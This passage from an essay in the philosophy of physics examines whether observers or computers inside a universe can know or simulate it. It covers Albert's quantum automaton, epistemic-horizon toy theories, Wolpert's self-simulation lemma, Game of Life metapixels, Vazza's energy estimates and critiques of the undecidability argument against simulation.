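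Being correlated with something is also not enough to know it. *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?* (2025) discusses a theorem by the physicist Časlav Brukner about observers as small as a qubit. In the table's first condition, the two qubits agree along both axes. If agreement were knowledge, the memory qubit would know the outside qubit's spin along both axes, but quantum mechanics does not allow both to be definite at once.

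### Albert's automaton

In 1983 the philosopher of physics David Albert argued that an observer inside a system can have an advantage over one outside it. He imagined an automaton that obeys quantum mechanics and measures whether an electron's spin is up or down.

If the electron starts in an equal superposition and nothing collapses, the electron and the automaton end up in a joint superposition. In one part, the spin is up and the automaton has recorded "up", and in the other, the spin is down and the automaton has recorded "down". A physicist outside could in principle test whether the pair is in this joint state, and the result would certainly be yes. The automaton can also predict this result and store the prediction in a second part of its memory that the test does not act on.

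The automaton can now predict both that the joint test will give "yes" and, from its first record, that a check of the spin will give, for example, "up". The physicist outside cannot make both predictions with certainty. While the joint state lasts, the physicist gives "up" a probability of one-half. Checking the spin would reveal its value but destroy the joint state, and the joint test would then give "yes" only half the time. The automaton would destroy the joint state in the same way if it told anyone its first record, so it can never share both predictions while both are reliable.

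*Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998) argues that people have drawn the wrong conclusion from such cases. It holds that we can predict and measure two incompatible quantities but cannot know both values at the same time.

What the automaton knows depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. On the textbook view, an electron in the joint state has no definite spin, so the automaton has no value to know. If measurements collapse the wave function, the joint state never arises. On Everett's view, the automaton has two versions, each with a correct record of its own branch.

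Even if the automaton knows both facts, this does not contradict Breuer. The joint state covers the electron and the first part of the memory, while the prediction about the joint test is in the second part. One part of the automaton has information about another part, but no part has an exact measurement of the whole.

### Limits in deterministic theories

Observers can face similar limits even in a deterministic theory where every particle has an exact position. One such theory is Bohmian mechanics, in which the wave function guides the particles. It makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics.

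In 1992 Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì used this theory to derive what they called absolute uncertainty. They assumed that the universe began in a typical arrangement and that all records consist of the positions of particles, such as the ink on a page, and showed that no record can then locate a particle more precisely than the particle's wave function does. If the wave function gives a 70 per cent chance that an electron is in the left half of a box, no record outside the box can improve on that figure. Someone can look inside, but this changes the wave function and makes the electron's later motion less predictable. Antony Valentini has questioned the assumption about how the universe began, and argues that an untypical early universe would have allowed observers to know more.

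In 2004 the physicist Robert Spekkens proposed a toy theory that limits what an observer can know about a system. In the simplest case, the system is always in one of four states, numbered 1 to 4. Specifying the state takes two bits, but an observer can know only one. Suppose the observer knows that the state is 1 or 2, then measures whether it is 1 or 3 and gets the answer yes. The state must have been 1 before the measurement. But the measurement randomly leaves the system in state 1 or 3, so the observer still knows only one bit about its present state. The theory reproduces many quantum effects, including the impossibility of copying an unknown state, but not all the correlations between entangled particles.

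In *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024) derive Spekkens's rule instead of assuming it. They call any such limit on knowledge an epistemic horizon. In their theory, objects and observers are both made of classical particles, and an observer can directly read the positions of its own particles but not their momenta.

Suppose an observer uses a pointer to measure an object's position. The pointer starts at position 0 with momentum 3, and the object is at position 5 with momentum 2. The interaction adds the object's position to the pointer's and subtracts the pointer's momentum from the object's. The pointer then correctly shows 5, but the object's momentum has changed from 2 to −1. The observer cannot correct for this change, because it does not know the pointer's momentum.

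The observer could use a second pointer to measure the momentum of the first. But this would shift the first pointer's position by an amount that depends on the second pointer's unknown momentum, making the first pointer's reading unreliable. Using a third pointer to measure the second's momentum would make the second pointer's reading unreliable in the same way. Fankhauser and colleagues prove that no arrangement of pointers avoids this problem. An observer can learn the positions of two particles together, but not the position and momentum of the same particle.

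Their proof allows the observer to know the object's exact state at a past moment. An observer that measures the momentum and then the position knows both for the moment between the two measurements. But measuring the momentum disturbs the position, and measuring the position disturbs the momentum, so the observer does not know both before the first measurement or after the second.

Svozil suggests that in classical physics a very light measuring device could disturb an object as little as anyone liked, while in quantum mechanics the device must exchange at least one quantum with the object. This is compatible with the toy theory if the light device starts almost at rest. The observer then knows that the device's momentum is close to zero, which observers in the toy theory cannot know.

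### What the observer knows about its instrument

Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, investigate how much depends on such assumptions. They vary how much of its own state an observer can read and how much it knows about its instrument beforehand. They also separate learning an object's state before the measurement from learning its state afterwards. A repeatable measurement does both, because a second measurement of the same kind would give the same result. The last three columns of the table give how much of the object's state the observer can learn:

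| Readable part of observer | Known about instrument | State before | State after | Repeatable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Nothing | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| Half | Half | Half | Half | Half |
| Half | Everything | All | All | All |
| All | Nothing | All | Nothing | Nothing |
| All | Half | All | All | Half |
| All | Everything | All | All | All |

An observer that can read its own whole state can always learn exactly what state the object was in by swapping states with it. But the swap leaves the object in the instrument's old state, so a second measurement would give a different result. If the observer has only half the information about its instrument, it can learn no more than half of the object's state from a repeatable measurement. Perfect knowledge of the instrument would remove this limit, but perfect self-knowledge would not.

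An observer that can read only half of its own variables needs at least twice as many variables as an object to record that object's complete state.

Perfect knowledge of the instrument would also need a source, because in this theory no physical process can make an instrument's starting state better known than it already was. Gonda and colleagues suggest that the low entropy of the early universe might help explain why observers have usable instruments. They also treat what the observer knows about the instrument and the interaction as background information that the observer's record need not contain. A reasoner whose memory holds everything it knows would have to store this information too.

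These results do not fully explain quantum uncertainty. The toy theory matches only part of quantum mechanics, and Gonda and colleagues say extending it to the full theory is not straightforward. In the toy theory, an object always has an exact position and momentum, even if nobody can learn both. But *Physical unknowables* lists "value indefiniteness" among the unknowables of quantum physics. This term means that some quantities have no value until someone measures them. In that case, a description that gives no values for them may still be complete.

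### Holding a correct description and checking it

A memory could hold a correct description of the world's quantum state without any way to establish that the description is correct. The phrase "fifty qubits, all pointing up" specifies all 2.25 × 10¹⁵ numbers for one state of 50 qubits. Neither the no-cloning theorem nor Holevo's bound forbids writing this phrase down. The theorem prevents only the copying of an unknown state, and the bound does not apply because a reader gets the information from the phrase, not from the qubits. *Logic meets Wigner's Friend (and their Friends)* (2023) allows an observer to represent a system that includes the observer, although it holds that no system can observe itself.

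The size of the description can still be an obstacle, because most quantum states can't be described briefly. A typical state of only 300 qubits takes about 4 × 10⁹⁰ real numbers to write out. Even at one bit per number, that exceeds Lloyd's estimate of how much all the matter in the observable universe could store. A memory could therefore hold the world's quantum state only if that state, including any random outcomes, had an unusually short description.

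An intellect outside the world could test a reasoner's description by checking whether the world is in exactly the state described. If the description is right, an ideal test will certainly give a "yes" and leave the state unchanged. But a single "yes" would not prove the description correct, because a world whose true state had a 99 per cent overlap with the described one would also pass 99 times out of 100.

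The reasoner cannot perform this test on a world that includes its own memory. It can only check particular predictions, and as Vastola pointed out, checking them changes the state. The description could allow for this by also predicting what the reasoner will record. But by Breuer's argument, the reasoner could not tell which of the world-states that lead to the same record is correct.

Physicists can test a description of a hydrogen atom's state on huge numbers of atoms prepared in the same state. A reasoner can test the laws of nature this way, because the world contains many similar parts, but not a description of the whole world's state. If two descriptions predict the same records with the same probabilities, the reasoner can choose between them only on other grounds, such as simplicity.

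## Whether a universe can be simulated from inside itself

A computer simulates a universe if it works out later states of that universe from an earlier one. If the computer is part of the universe, it has to work out its own states too. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, sets out the seemingly decisive objection that such a computer would have to be more powerful than it is, because it would need to calculate everything it does itself as well as everything the rest of the universe does.

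The regress of models within models also seems to return, because the simulated universe contains a computer that is simulating the universe. A computer that had to run an endless series of simulations would never finish.

Wolpert answers both objections in the same paper, last revised in March 2026. People once used a similar argument to claim that no machine could copy itself without destroying itself, until von Neumann designed one that could.

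### The self-simulation lemma

Wolpert divides a universe into a computer, N, and its environment, W, which is everything else. Time moves in separate ticks, and a function g gives the state after t ticks:

g(t, w₀, n₀) = (wₜ, nₜ).

Here w₀ and n₀ are the starting states of the environment and the computer, and wₜ and nₜ are their later states. The "universe" can be an isolated region described coarsely, so the computer doesn't need to track every atom.

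The lemma makes two assumptions. The first is that g is computable, so a universal computer with enough memory and time could work out any later state. The second is that the universe contains a universal computer, which can start with any program and then read in data from its environment. Wolpert proves that for every future time T there is then a program p for which

output of p, given w₀ = g(T, w₀, p).

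The right-hand side is the state of the whole universe at time T, including the computer that started with program p. The same program works for every starting state of the environment. Such a program exists by Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets p use its own text as data. A mechanical procedure can construct p, but each choice of T generally needs its own program.

Wolpert concludes that people could be living in a simulation that they themselves are running. There would be two identical versions of them, and he thinks it would be meaningless to ask which was real.

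This is a claim about what is logically possible, and our universe may not satisfy its assumptions. If quantum measurements have random outcomes, for example, no program could calculate the later states from the starting one. Wolpert also leaves open whether the no-cloning theorem rules out self-simulation at the quantum level.

### Why the answer comes late

One of Wolpert's examples is a computer that does nothing for a while and then calculates. The outer cells of the 12-cell row can serve as its environment if the four memory cells give way to a computer whose memory can grow. Suppose the outer cells start as 10000000, and the task is to find the state of the whole world at tick 5. The computer starts with the number 5, a copy of the outer digits and a counter set to 0. It adds 1 to the counter at each tick, so at tick 5 its memory reads

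5, 10000000, 5.

The outer cells now hold 00000100, but the computer has not worked this out yet. It does so after tick 5, using its copy of the starting digits. It adds the result to its memory, along with r, a record of which step of its program it had reached at tick 5. Its memory then reads

5, 10000000, 5, r, 00000100.

This is a complete description of the world at tick 5. The first three entries give the contents of the memory, r describes the rest of the computer, and the last entry gives the outer cells. The regress never starts because at tick 5 the computer was still counting and had not begun simulating.

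Wolpert accepts that this may look like a mild form of cheating. It would be worse if the computer just copied the state of the outer cells at tick 5. To exclude that, he considers computers that are isolated from their environment once they have read its starting state. In another example, the computer runs continually and produces a series of descriptions, each of the world as it was when the computer finished the previous one. The computer therefore never catches up with the present, and every description takes up more memory.

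Wolpert proves that a computer that simulates itself and its environment cannot have a description of their state at a given time ready by that time. If it did, its memory at that time would have to hold descriptions of both the environment and the memory's own contents. Those contents would then be longer than themselves, which is impossible.

Wolpert's proof assumes that the answer spells out the environment and the computer separately. The six-cell memory that copied the rest of the row had no such delay, because its decoder used every digit twice. So the delay comes partly from the kind of answer Wolpert requires. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) points to a different source of delay. Simulating a machine takes more work than running it, so a machine with a fixed time limit cannot simulate itself within that limit.

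The delay also explains why the lemma does not conflict with Ismael's box, which flashes whichever light a predictor does not name. A self-simulating computer can work out which light the box flashed at noon, but it finishes after noon, when the box can no longer respond.

### How much memory the lemma needs

The lemma does not refute the counting argument, because in the lemma the environment has a fixed, finite number of states, while the computer can add memory as needed. In the waiting example, the environment holds eight digits. By the end, the computer's memory holds sixteen digits about the environment and three other entries, so the computer is larger than the environment it describes.

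If the computer's memory had a fixed size, the counting argument would apply as before. A program that works for every starting state of the environment may have to give as many different answers as the environment has states. Under the law of shifting digits it must, because different starting patterns always lead to different later ones, so the memory needs at least as many states as the environment.

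Wolpert imagines a laptop whose memory can grow by any finite amount, any number of times. In a finite world, the material for the extra memory would have to come from the environment, which would shrink as the computer grew. When he sketches how a region of our universe might satisfy the lemma, he assumes the region has infinitely many accessible degrees of freedom. If Davies is right that the universe will never contain more than about 10¹²² bits, no such region exists.

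Defenders of the storage argument can therefore accept the lemma, but they should base their case on the size of the rest of the universe rather than on the computer's need to simulate itself. Their opponents can use the lemma to prove that complete self-simulation is not contradictory, but it gives them no reason to think that a computer much smaller than its surroundings could simulate the whole universe, unless those surroundings have a short description.

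### The Game of Life inside the Game of Life

In the Game of Life, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Patterns in the game can carry out any computation, so they can also run the game itself, but simulating one cell for one step can take many cells and many steps.

Enthusiasts have built large patterns in the game of Life that each behave like a single cell. According to LifeWiki's *Unit cell*, David Bell built the first in 1996. Brice Due finished a later one in 2006 that looks bright when it is on and dark when it is off, so someone who zooms out from a grid of them sees an ordinary game of Life. According to *OTCA metapixel*, Due's pattern measures 2,048 by 2,048 cells, or about 4.2 million in total, and takes 35,328 ticks to simulate one tick.

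Ghassaei (2020) shows a square of 225 of these metapixels running a repeating pattern called Kok's Galaxy. One cycle of the pattern takes 225 cells and eight ticks on an ordinary grid, but more than 940 million cells and 282,624 ticks with metapixels.

Each cell of a metapixel could itself be a metapixel, and the costs then multiply. The last column of the table assumes a computer that updates the whole bottom grid a billion times per second:

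| Levels of simulation | Bottom cells per simulated cell | Bottom ticks per simulated tick | Time per simulated tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 × 10⁶ | 35,328 | 35 microseconds |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 1.2 seconds |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 4.4 × 10¹³ | 12 hours |
| 4 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 49 years |

An unbounded grid has room for any number of levels, but a finite grid does not. A grid of 10¹²⁰ cells, one for each bit in Lloyd's larger estimate for the universe, could hold a single simulated cell at level 18 and none at level 19. A more compact design would allow more levels, but even if each level only doubled the number of cells needed, the grid would be full before level 400.

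A finite patch of metapixels also cannot simulate itself in this way, because it has millions of times more cells than the pattern it displays. Royce's map fails for the same reason in a world of atoms. Wolpert's program avoids the problem by using a code instead of a picture.

The table gives the work needed to update every cell at every tick, but regular patterns allow shortcuts. Due designed the metapixel to run quickly in HashLife, an algorithm that stores what a block of cells turns into and reuses the result whenever the same block appears again. *Life Universe* (2023) describes a program that shows Life within Life without end, accurately and in real time, by analysing the metapixel as a set of smaller structures. Such methods work well because metapixels repeat the same few parts everywhere, and they would save much less work in a simulated world with little repetition.

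*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that nobody can simulate a universe from within, because the top computer would have to supply the computing power for every simulation below it. That would be a serious problem if all the simulations had to run at the same speed. But if the top computer already updates every cell of a simulated world, it does no extra work when someone in that world starts their own simulation, which runs more slowly.

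Another argument is that each simulated world must be computationally weaker than the one that runs it, so the chain must end in a world too weak to simulate anything. Wolpert says the self-simulation lemma disproves this, because a universe that simulates itself has the same computational power as its simulation. He is right if power means which problems a world can solve with unlimited time and memory. If either is limited, the table supports the older argument, since each further level has room for fewer cells and completes fewer ticks.

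### The energy needed to simulate the universe

A computer inside the observable universe would need all the bits and operations in Lloyd's totals to simulate that universe accurately, which would leave none for the people using the computer.

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, converts limits of this kind into energy, taking the number of bits from the Bekenstein bound. By a rule from thermodynamics, erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat. Vazza charges this amount for every bit and assumes that the computer is as cold as the microwave background, at 2.7 kelvin:

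| What the computer simulates | Bits | Energy in joules | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable universe | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ times all the energy in the observable universe |
| Earth in full detail | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵² | The entire mass of about 140,000 suns |
| Earth in low resolution | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ | Two minutes of the Sun's output |

These amounts only cover storing the first state, and Vazza expects each further time step to require about as much again. By this method, describing an object takes more energy than the object contains if its radius exceeds about 0.13 millimetres.

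The low-resolution Earth leaves out details too fine for any experiment to have revealed. Vazza sets the limit on its resolution using high-energy neutrinos, particles that can pass through the planet before the IceCube observatory at the South Pole detects them. The most energetic have a wavelength of about 10⁻²³ metres, so the simulation must be at least that fine throughout the Earth's interior.

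An advanced civilisation might be able to collect two minutes of sunlight. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* rejects this case too, arguing that no computer would be fast enough. Its test case is a black hole just large enough to store the data. According to Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an essay critical of Vazza, the black hole would need geological epochs to simulate one second. If each second took 10 million years, a computer running since the big bang would have simulated about 23 minutes.

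A heavier computer could work faster. If every bit may change in the time light takes to cross 10⁻²³ metres, simulating one second of the low-resolution Earth takes about 4 × 10⁸² operations. By the Margolus–Levitin limit, a computer with the mass of about 40 suns could do this in real time if all its energy went into computing. Nobody could build such a machine, but the laws Vazza relies on do not seem to forbid it.

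The figures for full detail are probably much too high, because ordinary matter holds far less information than the Bekenstein bound allows. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so at 10 bits per atom its exact state would take about 10⁵¹ bits to describe, not 10⁷⁵. That is still 10,000 times the 10⁴⁷ bits that Anders Sandberg, whom Vazza cites, estimated a realistic computer the size of Jupiter could store.

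The energy requirement is also open to question, because the rule applies to erasing bits, not storing them. Computers that never erase anything could in principle avoid it. Vazza replies that correcting errors always involves some erasing. That is true, but error correction would not require erasing the whole memory at every step.

All of this concerns computers that obey our laws of physics. Vazza allows that a universe with very different physical properties might be able to simulate ours.

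### Computing only what somebody observes

In the 2003 paper that began the modern debate about whether we live in a simulation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level was obviously infeasible without radically new physics. Simulators would only need to stop the simulated people from noticing anything odd, so they could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in compressed form and fill in microscopic details when someone used a microscope.

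Edge and Brown (2026) defend Bostrom's version in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, a commentary that takes its title from Vazza's paper. In their essay on Simulism, they compare such a simulation to a video game, which can show a car hitting a wall without simulating the wall's molecules. On this view, the simulators only have to produce a believable signal in a neutrino detector, without following the neutrino through the Earth.

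Simulators who fill in details only when someone looks have to remember what they have shown. Suppose they leave cell 3 of the 12-cell row undecided until the reasoner looks at it, and then choose 1. They must store that choice and apply the law to it, or the reasoner may later find a 0 where the 1 should have gone. The memory they need therefore depends on how much people observe and record, not directly on the size of the world.

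Simulating only what people notice might take surprisingly little data. Simulism cites an estimate by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that a person takes in and uses only about 10 bits per second. For 8 billion people, this comes to about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ bits a year, which would fit in less than two grams of DNA. But scientific instruments record far more than people notice, and the estimate does not include whatever it takes to simulate people's minds.

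Vazza answers that once simulated people did physics experiments, keeping many people's experiences consistent would soon become as demanding as simulating a planet. Simulism objects that he asserts this without argument. But Bostrom allowed an exception for machines that use unobserved microscopic events to produce results people can check, such as a large quantum computer. If such a computer found the prime factors of a very long number, anyone could multiply them to check the answer, so the simulators would have to get it right. No known method lets an ordinary computer find such factors quickly. The simulators would therefore need more computing power as the simulated people's technology improved, though not necessarily as much as Vazza calculates.

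Even if it worked perfectly, such a simulation would be a simplified model with details added on demand, not a complete description of a world. It might fool the people inside it, but it would not show that part of the world can hold a complete description of the whole.

### Whether undecidability rules out simulation

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that no computer inside or outside our universe could simulate it. They call the idea that we live in a simulation "logically impossible rather than merely implausible". They treat a complete theory of physics as a finite list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving results. The theory must include arithmetic, because physicists use arithmetic to calculate, and it must not contradict itself. Kurt Gödel proved that no such theory can prove every true statement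 about arithmetic. Faizal and colleagues conclude that the universe contains truths that no algorithm can reach, and that a simulation would miss them because it is an algorithm.

They cite undecidable problems in physics as evidence. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every possible quantum material, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next.

*Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025) replies that a computer can run a process without being able to prove everything about it. No general method can decide whether a pattern in the Game of Life will ever settle down, but a computer can still run the pattern by counting each cell's live neighbours and applying the rule. Undecidability would prevent a simulation only if the universe had to solve an uncomputable problem to get from one state to the next, and Redden points out that nobody has found a physical process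 that does.

This seems right, and it also applies to the energy gap. The undecidability result concerns idealised materials of unlimited size. Every real sample is finite, so a piece of metal can cool down without the question about infinite metals being settled.

Faizal and colleagues also rely on a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which says that a theory cannot prove, for any particular string, that its algorithmic complexity is above a certain limit. They take it to mean that a theory cannot decide any sentence above a certain complexity. But if n is a random number with a million digits, the sentence "n = n" is very complex and still easy to prove. Similarly, a computer with enough room could store the exact state of a black hole without proving anything about how complex that state is.

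In a later clarification, *Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything* (2026), Faizal, Krauss and colleagues explain that their claim is about nature, not human minds. They say that unprovable truths exist in the world just as solutions of Einstein's equations do. This does not answer Redden's objection. Suppose it is true but unprovable that a certain Life pattern never settles down. It is true because of what the pattern does at each tick, and a computer can calculate every tick. A simulation that kept running would never settle down either, so it would leave nothing out.

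Other critics object to different parts of the argument. *Discussion on Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* accepts that the universe cannot be a simulation but argues that physicists should stop seeking a theory that is both complete and consistent. Faizal and colleagues want physics to include a "non-algorithmic understanding" that would reach the unprovable truths. Against Professional Philosophy's *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (2026) describes this proposal as closer to theology or poetry than to physics.

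Undecidability does limit what people can find out about simulations. By Rice's theorem, no program can reliably decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute. Wolpert uses this to prove that no general method can tell which universes can simulate themselves. A universe could even simulate itself correctly up to some future time and then go wrong. Wolpert concludes that people living in a self-simulation could never be sure that theirs would stay correct.
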